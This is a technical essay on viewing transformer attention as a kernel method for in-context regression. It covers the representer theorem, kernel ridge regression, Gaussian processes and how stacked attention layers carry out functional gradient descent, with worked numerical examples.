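# Attention as a kernel method for in-context prediction: what it can express and what it explains

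## What does it mean to say that attention predicts like a kernel method?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, or vectors of numbers). It combines information from different positions using attention, an operation that compares tokens with one another. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. After training, such a model can often carry out a task that its prompt defines only by example. Given a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and then an unlabelled one, it outputs a sensible label. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means predicting the label of a new input from labelled examples in the prompt, with the model's weights fixed. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, describes the mechanism as an open question.

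Kernel methods come from statistics and machine learning and are much older than attention. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts at a new input by adding up contributions from the data points, each scaled by its similarity to that input. Attention looks similar, since it compares one token with many others and adds up their contents in proportion to the results. This suggests an explanation of in-context learning in which the examples in the prompt serve as the data points and the attention weights serve as the similarities. How much this explains depends on how strictly one defines "kernel" and on which transformers the claim is about: those that could exist in principle, small ones that researchers train for the purpose, or the language models that people use.

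### The prediction task

Most of the theory replaces text with numbers. A prompt contains a context of n pairs (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_n, y_n), followed by one more input x, the query. Each x_i is a vector and each label y_i is a single number. Some unknown function f produced the labels, perhaps with noise, and the model has to estimate f(x). Because f may change from one prompt to the next, the weights have to store a procedure for getting an answer from the examples, rather than the answer itself. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, similarly distinguishes training, which changes the weights over many tasks, from prompting, which changes only the activations, the temporary values inside the network.

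The numerical version leaves out nearly everything about language, but it provides a known standard of comparison. For instance, if f is linear and the labels have no noise, ordinary least squares recovers f from enough varied examples, so one can check whether a transformer does the same.

In *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023) write the prompt as a matrix with one column per token. Column i holds x_i with y_i beneath it. The last column holds the query x with a zero beneath it, where the prediction will appear.

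### One attention head as a weighted sum of labels

A transformer layer usually runs several attention operations, or heads, side by side. A single head has three matrices of weights. It multiplies every token e by them to get a query vector W_Q e, a key vector W_K e and a value vector W_V e. Write q for the query vector of the last token, and k_i and v_i for the key and value of example i. The head's output at the last token is

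output = Σ_i a(q, k_i) v_i

where a is the attention weight. In a standard transformer the weight is a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

a(q, k_i) = exp(q·k_i / √m) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √m)

Here m is the dimension of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores on a similar scale for heads of different sizes. Linear attention, a simplification that theorists favour, drops the exponential and the division and uses a(q, k_i) = q·k_i. Cheng and colleagues leave the function a unspecified, so their formula covers both cases and others.

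Now choose the matrices. Let W_Q and W_K keep the input part of each token and discard the label part, and let W_V do the reverse. Then q is x, each k_i is x_i and each v_i is y_i, and the output becomes

output = Σ_i a(x, x_i) y_i

That is a sum of the examples' labels, each weighted by the similarity of its input to the query. The layer adds this output to what the token already held, so the empty label slot now contains the sum. The last token could also attend to itself. Because its label slot starts empty, this adds zero under linear attention, but under softmax it would enlarge the divisor and shrink the prediction, so Cheng and colleagues mask the last token out of the sum.

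The matrices W_Q and W_K can stretch, rotate or drop some of x's coordinates before the comparison, so training can change which inputs count as similar. Zhao warns about the word "kernel" in the case of deep networks. A classical kernel is a fixed function of two inputs, but the keys in a later layer come from hidden states that have already mixed information from the whole prompt, so the similarity between two examples can depend on all the other examples.

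### What a kernel is

In the strict sense, a kernel k(x, x') meets two conditions. It is symmetric, so k(x, x') = k(x', x). Also, for any finite set of points x_i, the matrix K with entries k(x_i, x_j) is positive semi-definite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalue. Equivalently, Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is never negative for any real numbers c_i.

The second condition is required because it makes k an inner product of transformed inputs. Every kernel has a feature map φ, a rule that turns each input into a (possibly infinite) list of numbers, such that k(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x'). The double sum above is then the squared length of Σ_i c_i φ(x_i), so it cannot be negative.

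Three kernels are common in work on attention. The linear kernel is x·x', with feature map φ(x) = x. The exponential kernel is exp(x·x'), up to a scaling of the exponent, and it is the numerator of softmax attention when queries and keys use the same matrix. Its features come from the power series of the exponential, as *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms* (2026) explains. For a single number x, they are the infinite list 1, x, x²/√2, x³/√6, and so on. Multiplying the lists for x and x' term by term and adding the products gives the series for exp(xx'). The Gaussian kernel of width 1 is exp(−|x − x'|²/2). It is the exponential kernel with each feature vector φ(x) multiplied by exp(−|x|²/2), which gives every vector length one. Similarity then depends only on the distance between two points and falls towards zero as they move apart.

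Each kernel generates its own space of functions, the reproducing-kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Take all functions of the form

f(x) = Σ_i c_i k(x, x_i)

for any finite set of points x_i and any coefficients c_i, and add the limits of such sums. The inner product between k(·, x) and k(·, x') is defined as k(x, x'). (The dot marks the argument left free, so k(·, x) is the function that gives every point its similarity to x.) It follows that the squared norm of f is Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j). It also follows that

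⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ = Σ_i c_i k(x_i, x) = f(x)

The inner product of f with k(·, x) equals f(x), which is called the reproducing property. By this property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference between f(x) and f(x') is at most the norm of f times the distance between k(·, x) and k(·, x'). A function with a small norm therefore cannot change much between two points that are similar under the kernel, and in this sense the norm measures complexity. For the linear kernel, the space contains only the functions w·x, and the norm is the length of w, which is the steepness of the slope. The Gaussian kernel's space contains a much wider variety of curves, and the jagged ones have larger norms.

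*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) derives a kernel of this strict kind from linearised attention. The kernel's matrix on the training points is the cube of their matrix of inner products. The kernel's functions have the same form, with one coefficient per data point.

Ordinary attention usually fails the strict definition. Attention learns W_Q and W_K separately, so the score of x against x' generally differs from the score of x' against x. Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, therefore use the term "generalized" kernel. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric, indefinite kernel, where "indefinite" means that negative eigenvalues are allowed. With a negative eigenvalue,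 the double sum that defines the squared norm can be negative, and then there is no norm, no RKHS in the usual sense and no least complex function to look for.

In f(x) = Σ_i c_i e(x, x_i), we call e the expansion function. It multiplies each example's coefficient c_i. We use a neutral term because e may be a kernel or a softmax weight, which is not a kernel.

### A small example

Suppose the context has three pairs, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the query is 3. A person would probably continue the line and answer 3. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the matrix K for the three inputs has ones on its diagonal, 0.607 for neighbouring points and 0.135 for the outer pair. Its eigenvalues are all positive, at about 0.21, 0.86 and 1.93.

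The query lies at distances 3, 2 and 1 from the examples, so the three weights are exp(−4.5) = 0.011, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The weighted sum of labels is

0.011 × 0 + 0.135 × 1 + 0.607 × 2 = 1.35

The same recipe gives wildly different answers with other kernels.

| Kernel | Weights on the examples at 0, 1 and 2 | Weighted sum of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, xx' | 0, 3, 6 | 15 |
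| Exponential, exp(xx') | 1, 20.1, 403.4 | 827 |
| Gaussian, width 1 | 0.011, 0.135, 0.607 | 1.35 |

None of these is a good prediction, and the Gaussian sum does not reproduce the labels of its own examples. As a function of x it is k(x, 1) + 2k(x, 2), a member of the Gaussian RKHS with squared norm 7.43. Its values at 0, 1 and 2 are 0.88, 2.21 and 2.61, but the labels are 0, 1 and 2. The kernels of nearby examples overlap, and a plain sum counts the overlap twice. The two standard repairs are to divide by the sum of the weights, as softmax does, or to replace the labels with coefficients found by solving a system of linear equations, as kernel ridge regression does.

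Least squares, which does predict 3 here, also predicts with a weighted sum of the labels. For a line through the origin, the weight on example i is x·x_i divided by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 5. The weights are then 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and 0.6 × 1 + 1.2 × 2 = 3. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (Shen, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in a table of "interaction kernels", which pairs each class of functions with a suitable way of weighting the labels. But the divisor depends on the context, and replacing the example at 2 with one at 3 would change it from 5 to 10. A great many procedures predict with a weighted sum of labels, so knowing only that a method does this tells us rather little about it. The kernel account adds that the weights come from a similarity function fixed before the prompt arrives, or at least from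 one that attention can compute.

### Where the idea came from

The formula predates its application to transformers. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, classified an image by an attention-weighted sum of the labels of a few example images, and noted that with a kernel as the attention function this is "akin to a kernel density estimator". Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, rewrote the transformer's softmax attention as a kernel smoother, a weighted average with weights in proportion to kernel scores, and then tried other kernels. On German–English translation, the exponential kernel scored 33.98 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality on which higher is better. The Gaussian kernel scored 34.26 and a squared dot product 32.72. The model with the linear kernel failed to train, which they attributed to the kernel's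 negative scores. Forcing W_Q and W_K to be equal, which makes the exponential kernel a kernel in the strict sense, lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Asymmetry thus seems to have mattered little on that task, at the scale of 2019 models. But the values in that smoother were representations of words, and nobody was yet treating them as labels of examples in a regression problem.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) took that step in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose we fit a linear function w·x to the context by gradient descent on the loss (1/2n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)², starting from w = 0. One step with learning rate η moves w to (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, so the prediction at the query x is (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x). This is the linear-kernel sum times a constant, and a single linear attention head can compute it, up to a sign that the output stage reverses. In the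 small example the prediction is 15η/3, which is exactly 3 when the learning rate is 0.6. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the matrices explicitly. They also showed how an earlier layer can join each input to its label when the two arrive as separate tokens, as they do in text. If a small neural network m first transforms the inputs, the linear kernel becomes m(x)·m(x'), and the same head can handle nonlinear functions. They were still wary of the kernel-smoothing view because it considers only one layer. Several layers can carry out several gradient steps, and the result is no longer a similarity-weighted sum of the original labels.

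### Three claims that need different evidence

"Attention does kernel regression" can mean three things, and papers often conflate them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) criticized the same problem in work on gradient descent in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, and their criticism also applies to work on kernels.

The weakest claim is that some setting of the weights makes attention compute the function in question. We can prove it by constructing such weights, and the W_Q, W_K and W_V chosen above already do this for one head. Cheng and colleagues prove a version for any kernel, provided the attention function a equals that kernel. Such results limit which functions we can say a transformer is unable to compute, but they don't show how likely the required weights are. Cheng and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether training arrives at such constructions.

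A stronger claim is that training finds these weights. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that, for one layer of linear attention on random linear regression tasks, the weights that minimize the training loss carry out one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on tasks with ten examples each and found that, after a rescaling, its weights matched their construction. Inspecting the weights is useful because different procedures can give the same outputs. On the small example, least squares and one gradient step with η = 0.6 both predict 3. If the pair (2, 2) is changed to (3, 3), least squares still finds a slope of 1, but the gradient step gives a slope of 2. The two procedures can only be told apart by testing on different kinds of contexts or by inspecting the weights.

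The strongest claim is that a deployed language model uses its examples in this way. Evidence from small transformers transfers poorly to such a model because the training differs, as Shen, Mishra and Khashabi stress. Researchers train the small transformers only on sequences of pairs (x_i, y_i) followed by a query, drawn from the same family of tasks used for testing. A language model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, where neat lists of labelled examples are rare. Any ability it has to learn from a prompt is a by-product of that training, in a network with many layers, many heads and no column reserved for the label. Neither a proof that suitable weights exist nor a small model that learned them under a purpose-built training objective shows that this network has them.

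## What does the representer theorem prove, and what does it leave out?

Adding up labels weighted by similarity is crude, and in the small example above it did not reproduce even the labels it was given. Sums of this form are still worth studying because they include the best solutions to a broad class of fitting problems. By the representer theorem, the function in an RKHS that best balances a close fit to the examples against a small norm is a kernel-weighted sum over those examples. But its coefficients are usually not the labels, and a single attention layer generally cannot compute them.

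### The theorem and its proof

Kimeldorf and Wahba proved the original version in *Some results on Tchebycheffian spline functions and stochastic processes* (1971), for squared errors and a penalty proportional to the squared norm. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, extended it to a much larger family of problems. Take a kernel k and its RKHS, and look for the function f in that space that minimizes

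C(f(x_1), ..., f(x_n)) + g(‖f‖)

The loss C measures how badly the values of f at the example inputs match the labels. It can be any function of those values, and it can be infinite wherever f misses a label, which turns the problem into exact interpolation. The penalty g must be a strictly increasing function of the norm. Every minimizer then has the form

f(x) = Σ_i c_i k(x, x_i)

with one coefficient for each example.

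The proof splits f into s + v, where s is a combination of the functions k(·, x_i) and v is orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, v(x_j) = ⟨v, k(·, x_j)⟩ = 0 for every example j, so f and s have the same values at the example inputs and therefore the same loss. By Pythagoras, ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖v‖². If v is not zero, dropping it lowers the penalty without changing the loss, so f was not a minimizer.

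The loss depends on f only through the values f(x_i), so the argument does not require it to be convex. The theorem does not guarantee that a minimizer exists or is unique. If g is flat over some range, dropping v may leave the penalty unchanged, in which case some minimizer has the stated form but others may not.

The Gaussian kernel's RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, but with three examples in the context, three numbers determine the best function. When the target is a regularized fit in a known RKHS, restricting a model to sums over the context examples does not make the fit worse.

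Schölkopf and colleagues also describe two variants in which the solution has a term besides the kernel sum. In the first, part of the function, such as a constant or a straight line, carries no penalty, and that part is the extra term. In the small example, an unpenalized straight line would pass through all three points with no kernel terms, and the prediction at 3 would be 3. In the second variant, the penalty measures distance from a default function f_0 instead of from zero, and the solution is f_0 plus a kernel sum. Training could easily leave such a default in a transformer's weights, and the sum over the context would then describe only the correction to it.

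### Which penalties qualify

The proof requires a penalty that grows with the RKHS norm, and few other penalties work. Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil (2008), in *When is there a representer theorem?*, proved that for a differentiable penalty Ω on a space of at least two dimensions, the interpolation problem always has a solution in the span of the data if and only if Ω is a nondecreasing function of the norm.

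Their argument starts from a geometric condition, which is that adding an orthogonal component never lowers the penalty:

Ω(w + p) ≥ Ω(w) whenever p is orthogonal to w

This condition is sufficient for the theorem, by the same splitting as before. It is also necessary. In a problem with the single constraint ⟨z, w⟩ = ⟨w, w⟩, the vectors z that satisfy the constraint are exactly those of the form w + p, with p orthogonal to w. Only w itself is a multiple of w, so if the theorem holds, w must be a minimizer. As w moves around a sphere centred on the origin, each small movement is orthogonal to w, so the penalty does not change and can depend only on the length of w.

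Later work removed the smoothness assumption. *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces* (Dinuzzo and Schölkopf, 2012) needs only lower semicontinuity, which roughly means that the penalty may jump but must take the lower value at the jump. *Characterizing the Representer Theorem* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2013) drops continuity altogether. Its condition is that a function with a strictly larger norm never has a smaller penalty. Under this condition, the penalty can differ between functions of equal norm, but only at countably many values of the norm.

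The restriction excludes some popular penalties. Statisticians often penalize the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because this favours weight vectors with many zeros. Suppose the context has one example, x_1 = (1, 2) with label 2, and we want a linear function w·x that fits it exactly. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is w = (0, 1), which is not a multiple of x_1. A linear attention head that compares the raw inputs can produce only multiples of x_1, such as the shortest solution, w = (0.4, 0.8). So when only a few coordinates matter for the tasks, the theorem gives no reason to expect that a kernel sum is the best form.

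### Finding the coefficients

Kernel ridge regression is the case with squared errors and a squared norm. It minimizes

Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖²

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. By the theorem we can substitute f = Σ_i c_i k(·, x_i). The values of f at the examples are then the entries of Kc, and the squared norm is c·Kc, so the problem becomes

minimize |y − Kc|² + λ c·Kc

The gradient is zero when K((K + λI)c − y) = 0, and the solution of

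(K + λI)c = y

satisfies this. The matrix K + λI always has an inverse, since K has no negative eigenvalue and λ is positive. If K itself is singular, other choices of c also satisfy the gradient condition, but they all describe the same function.

A more general formula shows what these coefficients mean. For any convex, differentiable loss V and the penalty (λ/2)‖f‖², *Density Estimation in Infinite Dimensional Exponential Families* (2013) derives the equation

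λc + ∇V(Kc) = 0

With V equal to half the sum of squared errors, this becomes c_i = (y_i − f(x_i))/λ. Each coefficient is the remaining error at its example, divided by λ. That error depends on f, and f depends on every example, so the coefficients must be computed together.

In the small example with the Gaussian kernel, we can let λ shrink to zero and solve Kc = y. The coefficients are about (−0.17, −0.19, 2.14). The resulting function passes through all three points. Its squared norm is 4.09, against 7.43 for the plain sum of labels, so it fits the data better and is also less complex. At the query it predicts

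0.011 × (−0.17) + 0.135 × (−0.19) + 0.607 × 2.14 = 1.27

This prediction is even further from 3 than the plain sum's 1.35, but the calculation is correct. The fitted function has the smallest norm of all functions in this RKHS that pass through the three points, and with a Gaussian kernel, such minimum-norm functions return towards zero away from the data. With the linear kernel, kernel ridge regression gives a line of slope 5/(5 + λ), and its prediction at 3 approaches 3 as λ approaches zero. The representer theorem applies to both kernels and doesn't help choose between them.

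### The same prediction from a Gaussian process

Probability theory leads to the same formula by another route. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. Suppose f is a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero, in which f(x) and f(x') have covariance k(x, x'), and each label is f(x_i) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². For jointly Gaussian quantities, the estimate of f(x) with the smallest expected squared error is a weighted sum of the labels, Σ_i w_i y_i. Write k_x for the list of similarities k(x, x_1), ..., k(x, x_n). The expected squared error is

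k(x, x) − 2 w·k_x + w·(K + σ²I)w

and it is smallest when (K + σ²I)w = k_x. The prediction is therefore

k_x·(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

which is the kernel ridge prediction with λ = σ². It is also the posterior mean, the average of f(x) over all the functions that the process could have produced, weighted by how well they agree with the labels. If the tasks really do come from a Gaussian process with a known kernel and noise level, no procedure of any kind has a lower expected squared error. This makes kernel ridge regression a natural standard against which to measure a trained transformer.

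The Gaussian process also gives an error bar. In the small example without noise, the remaining variance at the query is 0.52, so the prediction is 1.27 with a standard deviation of 0.72. The answer 3, which continues the line, is 2.4 standard deviations above the prediction, so it would be rather surprising if the data came from a process with this kernel.

### What one attention layer computes instead

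With a kernel as its attention function, the attention head from the previous section gives example i the coefficient y_i, whereas the optimal coefficients are (K + λI)⁻¹y. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two by treating the keys as training inputs, the values as noisy observations and the queries as test inputs. Kernel attention multiplies the query–key similarities directly by the values, while the Gaussian process first multiplies the values by the inverse matrix.

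The inverse matters because it lets the examples interact. The table shows what happens in the small example, without a ridge penalty, when only the last label changes.

| Labels | Method | Coefficients for the examples at 0, 1 and 2 | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | One layer | 0, 1, 2 | 1.35 |
| 0, 1, 2 | Optimal | −0.17, −0.19, 2.14 | 1.27 |
| 0, 1, 3 | One layer | 0, 1, 3 | 1.95 |
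| 0, 1, 3 | Optimal | 0.50, −1.71, 3.97 | 2.18 |

The example at 1 keeps its label, but its optimal coefficient drops from −0.19 to −1.71. The larger coefficient at 2 also raises the function at 1, so the coefficient at 1 must fall for the function to still match the label there. In one attention layer, the value map reads each token separately, so its coefficient stays equal to 1. Repeated examples cause a similar problem. If the pair (2, 2) appears twice in the prompt, the one-layer prediction rises from 1.35 to 2.56, but the function of smallest norm through the points does not change.

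In some situations the gap is small. When λ is much larger than the eigenvalues of K, the inverse is close to I/λ, and the optimal coefficients are nearly proportional to the labels. The same is true when the examples lie so far apart that K is close to the identity matrix. With a linear kernel there is another way out, because we can write the ridge prediction as

x·(Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ_i y_i x_i

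Here the matrix to be inverted has one row and one column per input coordinate. If that matrix is nearly the same in every prompt, as it will be for long contexts with inputs from one distribution, training can store its inverse in W_Q and W_K. A single linear head then comes close to ridge regression on typical prompts, but is inaccurate on prompts whose inputs have an unusual spread.

We can learn very little about the quality of a fit from its form. The plain sum of labels, for example, is a regularized fit for a rather odd loss, V = −Σ_i y_i f(x_i), which rewards f for matching the sign of each label and for being large, with no limit. With this loss, the general equation above gives c_i = y_i/λ. The loss never penalizes overshooting, which is consistent with the plain sum overshooting all three labels in the small example. So a transformer whose predictions are kernel sums could be solving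 a good regression problem or a bad one, and only the coefficients would distinguish them.

Mahfoozi and colleagues deal with the gap by building a matrix inverse into the layer. The number of operations needed to invert the full matrix grows with the cube of the sequence length, so they approximate the kernel with M random features and invert an M × M matrix instead. The number of operations then grows linearly with length, and the layer also produces a variance for each token. Ordinary transformers have no built-in inverse, but successive layers can gradually approach the optimal coefficients.

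### Similarities that are not symmetric

So far the attention function has been a true kernel. Ordinary attention usually isn't one, because its query and key maps are separate. Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2024) make the same point about softmax attention in most transformers in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*. Mahfoozi and colleagues obtain symmetry by setting W_Q = W_K, and point out that this reduces what the layer can express. The matrices don't have to be equal, since it would be enough for W_QᵀW_K to be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Equal matrices did little harm in the translation experiment by Tsai and colleagues, but that is weak evidence about in-context regression.

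The proof fails when queries and keys have different features. The similarity is then φ_Q(x)·φ_K(x_i), and an attention sum is a linear function w·φ_Q(x) with weight vector w = Σ_i c_i φ_K(x_i). If we penalize the length of w, the representer theorem places the best w in the span of the examples' query features φ_Q(x_i), but attention can only produce combinations of their key features. In an extreme case, W_Q leaves inputs unchanged and W_K rotates them by a right angle. A single example at (1, 0) then has the key (0, 1), so its similarity to its own input is zero, and no coefficient can make the function fit a nonzero label. Training would presumably avoid such weights, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best function is among these sums.

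Negative eigenvalues cause a different problem, because they can make the squared norm negative. For single numbers, attention computes the symmetric similarity exp(−xx') if the query and key maps have opposite signs. For the points 1 and −1, the similarity matrix has 0.37 on the diagonal and 2.72 off it. With coefficients 1 and −1, the double sum that should be a squared norm is −4.70. A penalty on this "norm" falls as these coefficients are scaled up, and once λ exceeds 2.35 the ridge problem has no minimum.

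In *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, Wright and Gonzalez try to recover a representer theorem without either condition. (Kernels in the strict sense are also called Mercer kernels.) They replace the RKHS with a pair of Banach spaces, which have a norm but not necessarily an inner product. One space contains functions of the token that supplies the query, and the other contains functions of the token that supplies the key. A pairing between the spaces, linear in each argument, takes the place of the inner product. The exponential of the query–key score can then act as a reproducing kernel κ even though it is neither symmetric nor positive semi-definite.

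Their theorem concerns a pair of functions, f and g, that minimizes a loss plus a penalty on both norms. It does restore a finite description, with one coefficient per data point. The kernel sum, however, no longer equals the function. For the first of the two functions the result is

ι(f) = Σ_i ξ_i κ(x_i, ·)

where ι(f) is the derivative of the norm at f, and g has a matching formula. In a Hilbert space this derivative is f/‖f‖, which brings back the familiar theorem. In other spaces the relation between f and ι(f) is usually nonlinear. For a vector w in the plane with norm (w_1⁴ + w_2⁴)^(1/4), for instance, the derivative is proportional to (w_1³, w_2³). If the one data point is (1, 8), the derivative is a multiple of (1, 8), but w is a multiple of (1, 2). One coefficient still determines the solution, yet the solution is not a multiple of the data point, and adding up similarities would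 not compute it.

This theorem also uses different data, consisting of a target value for every pair of a query token and a key token, such as a desired attention score. It therefore describes how one might learn a similarity function, and it does not use the labels y_i of a prompt. Wright and Gonzalez also acknowledge that transformer training usually replaces the norm penalty with other forms of regularization, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

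The proof also has a problem. The theorem states that the pair (f, g) is unique, but (−f, −g) has the same norms and pairing values, so it fits equally well. The proof assumes that the pairs that fit the data form a convex set, but the pairs of numbers with product 1 include (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and not their midpoint (0, 0). The derivation of the sums similarly assumes that adding two pairs with product zero gives another such pair, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) add to (1, 1), which has product 1. I would not rely on this theorem for much more than the observation that a pair of spaces is a natural setting for asymmetric attention.

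### Similarities that change from layer to layer

Depth breaks another of the theorem's conditions, even if every layer uses a symmetric kernel. Later layers compare hidden states, which carry information from the other examples, including their labels, so the kernel in the second layer can depend on the labels it is supposed to help fit. If each hidden state h(x_i) depended only on its own input, k(h(x), h(x')) would also be a kernel and the theorem would apply to it.

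For any prompt, we could still write down the second layer's kernel matrix and solve for the best coefficients, but a small norm would then mean very little. For any nonzero function f, the product f(x)f(x') is a kernel, and f has norm one in its RKHS. If the network's kernel can depend on the labels, almost any fit can therefore have a small norm. The theorem is informative only when the kernel, and with it the measure of complexity, is fixed before the labels are known.

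Constructions that use the theorem across many layers therefore keep the inputs fixed. Mishra, Patel and Tewari (2025), in *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent*, do this for transformers whose tokens are whole functions, such as the state of a physical system at one moment. Their proof uses a generalized representer theorem. The query and key maps are the identity, and the value map has zeros wherever it could alter an input, so only the label slots change from layer to layer. Every layer then applies the same kernel to the same inputs. If the tasks come from a Gaussian process with that kernel, the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of layers goes to infinity.

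## How can several attention layers fit a function in an RKHS?

A single attention layer uses each example's label as its coefficient, but the best coefficients solve a system of equations that couples all the examples. One can solve this system without inverting a matrix by starting from the zero function and repeatedly correcting it based on how far it misses each label. Cheng and colleagues show that when the attention function is a kernel, one layer can make one such correction, so a stack of l layers can carry out l steps of gradient descent in the kernel's RKHS.

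### Gradient descent on a function

Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a list of numbers. Here it adjusts a function f, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors on the context:

L(f) = ½ Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))²

To find the gradient, move f slightly in the direction of another function g in the RKHS. The rate of change of L(f + tg) at t = 0 is −Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) g(x_i). By the reproducing property, g(x_i) equals ⟨g, k(·, x_i)⟩, so the rate of change is the inner product of g with

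−Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) k(·, x_i)

This function is the gradient. A step of size δ against it gives functional gradient descent:

f_{l+1} = f_l + δ Σ_i (y_i − f_l(x_i)) k(·, x_i)

Each step adds a copy of the kernel centered at each example, scaled by the current error there. If f_0 = 0, every later f_l is a sum of kernels centered at the examples, which is the form given by the representer theorem. The coefficient of example i in f_l is δ times the sum of the errors at that example over all earlier steps.

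Each update needs only one pass of attention because the gradient uses the RKHS inner product, so the update adds δ(y − Kc) to the coefficients c. Gradient descent directly on c, with the loss ½|y − Kc|², would instead add δK(y − Kc), and the extra factor of K would take a second pass.

Cheng and colleagues define the gradient slightly differently, as the steepest direction of unit length, which multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on the prompt. Fixed weights cannot supply that factor, so for a transformer that handles many prompts, the construction is plain gradient descent with step sizes chosen in advance.

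### The label slot holds the error

The prompt has the layout described earlier, with a zero in the query's label slot. In every layer, W_Q and W_K pass the inputs through unchanged and ignore the label slots. The value matrix is zero except for the entry that multiplies the label slot, which is −δ. Write s_i for the slot of example i and s for the slot of the query. Every token attends to the n examples, and no token attends to the query, so one layer makes these changes:

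s_i → s_i − δ Σ_j k(x_i, x_j) s_j

s → s − δ Σ_j k(x, x_j) s_j

The inputs stay the same. After l layers, the slots hold

s_i = y_i − f_l(x_i) and s = −f_l(x)

The proof is by induction. Before the first layer, f_0 = 0 and the slots hold y_i and 0, so the statement holds. Suppose it holds after l layers. The sum in the update for s_i is then Σ_j k(x_i, x_j)(y_j − f_l(x_j)), and δ times this sum is f_{l+1}(x_i) − f_l(x_i). Subtracting this from y_i − f_l(x_i) leaves y_i − f_{l+1}(x_i). The query's slot holds −f_l(x) and changes by the same rule, so it becomes −f_{l+1}(x). Reversing its sign after the last layer gives the prediction.

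In effect, the query is an extra example with label zero that no other token can attend to. The examples' slots also have to change in every layer, because the next correction depends on the remaining errors. These changes let the examples interact, which a single layer does not allow.

In the small example, with the Gaussian kernel and a step size of 1, the slots develop as follows.

| Layers | Errors at 0, 1 and 2 | Prediction at 3 |
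|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.88, −1.21, −0.61 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.82, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 3 | −0.66, −1.01, −0.66 | 1.46 |
| No limit | 0, 0, 0 | 1.27 |

The first layer produces the plain sum of labels, which overshoots at all three examples. The second layer overcorrects. The predictions keep oscillating around the optimal value of 1.27 and stay within 0.01 of it only from layer 49 on.

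With the linear kernel, this procedure is ordinary gradient descent on regression weights. Every f_l has the form w_l·x, and the functional update becomes

w_{l+1} = w_l + δ Σ_i (y_i − w_l·x_i) x_i

This is the gradient step for least squares, and the matrices are essentially those of von Oswald and colleagues. In the small example, each step changes the slope from w to w + 5δ(1 − w). With δ = 0.1, the successive slopes are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the predictions at 3 are 1.5, 2.25 and 2.63, which approach 3.

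### Why many layers approach the inverse

Collect the errors after l layers in a vector r_l. Each layer multiplies it by I − δK, so r_l = (I − δK)^l y. The coefficients are δ times the sum of the errors so far:

c_l = δ (I + (I − δK) + ... + (I − δK)^{l−1}) y

This is a geometric series. If K is invertible and the powers of I − δK shrink to zero, the sum tends to K⁻¹y, the optimal coefficients for a fit without a ridge penalty.

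To see when the powers shrink, split the labels along the eigenvectors of K. In a direction with eigenvalue μ, each layer multiplies the error by 1 − δμ. The error dies out if this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, so for a positive eigenvalue δ must be below 2/μ. The largest eigenvalue sets the limit for the whole matrix:

δ < 2/μ_max

The proof by Cheng and colleagues mistakenly requires δ to be below the norm of K, which is μ_max itself. In the small example μ_max is 1.93, so the correct limit is 1.04, but the printed condition would allow steps of up to 1.93. With a step of 1.1 the predictions diverge, and the twentieth layer predicts −2.33. The mistake does not affect the theorem, which only needs some suitable step size to exist.

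The smallest eigenvalue determines how many layers are necessary. With many layers, the best constant step is 2/(μ_min + μ_max), which shrinks the errors along the eigenvectors for μ_min and μ_max equally fast. In the small example, this step is 0.94, and the prediction stays within 0.01 of its limit from layer 19 on, instead of layer 49. If two inputs almost coincide, K has an eigenvalue close to zero, and fitting the difference between their labels takes a great many layers.

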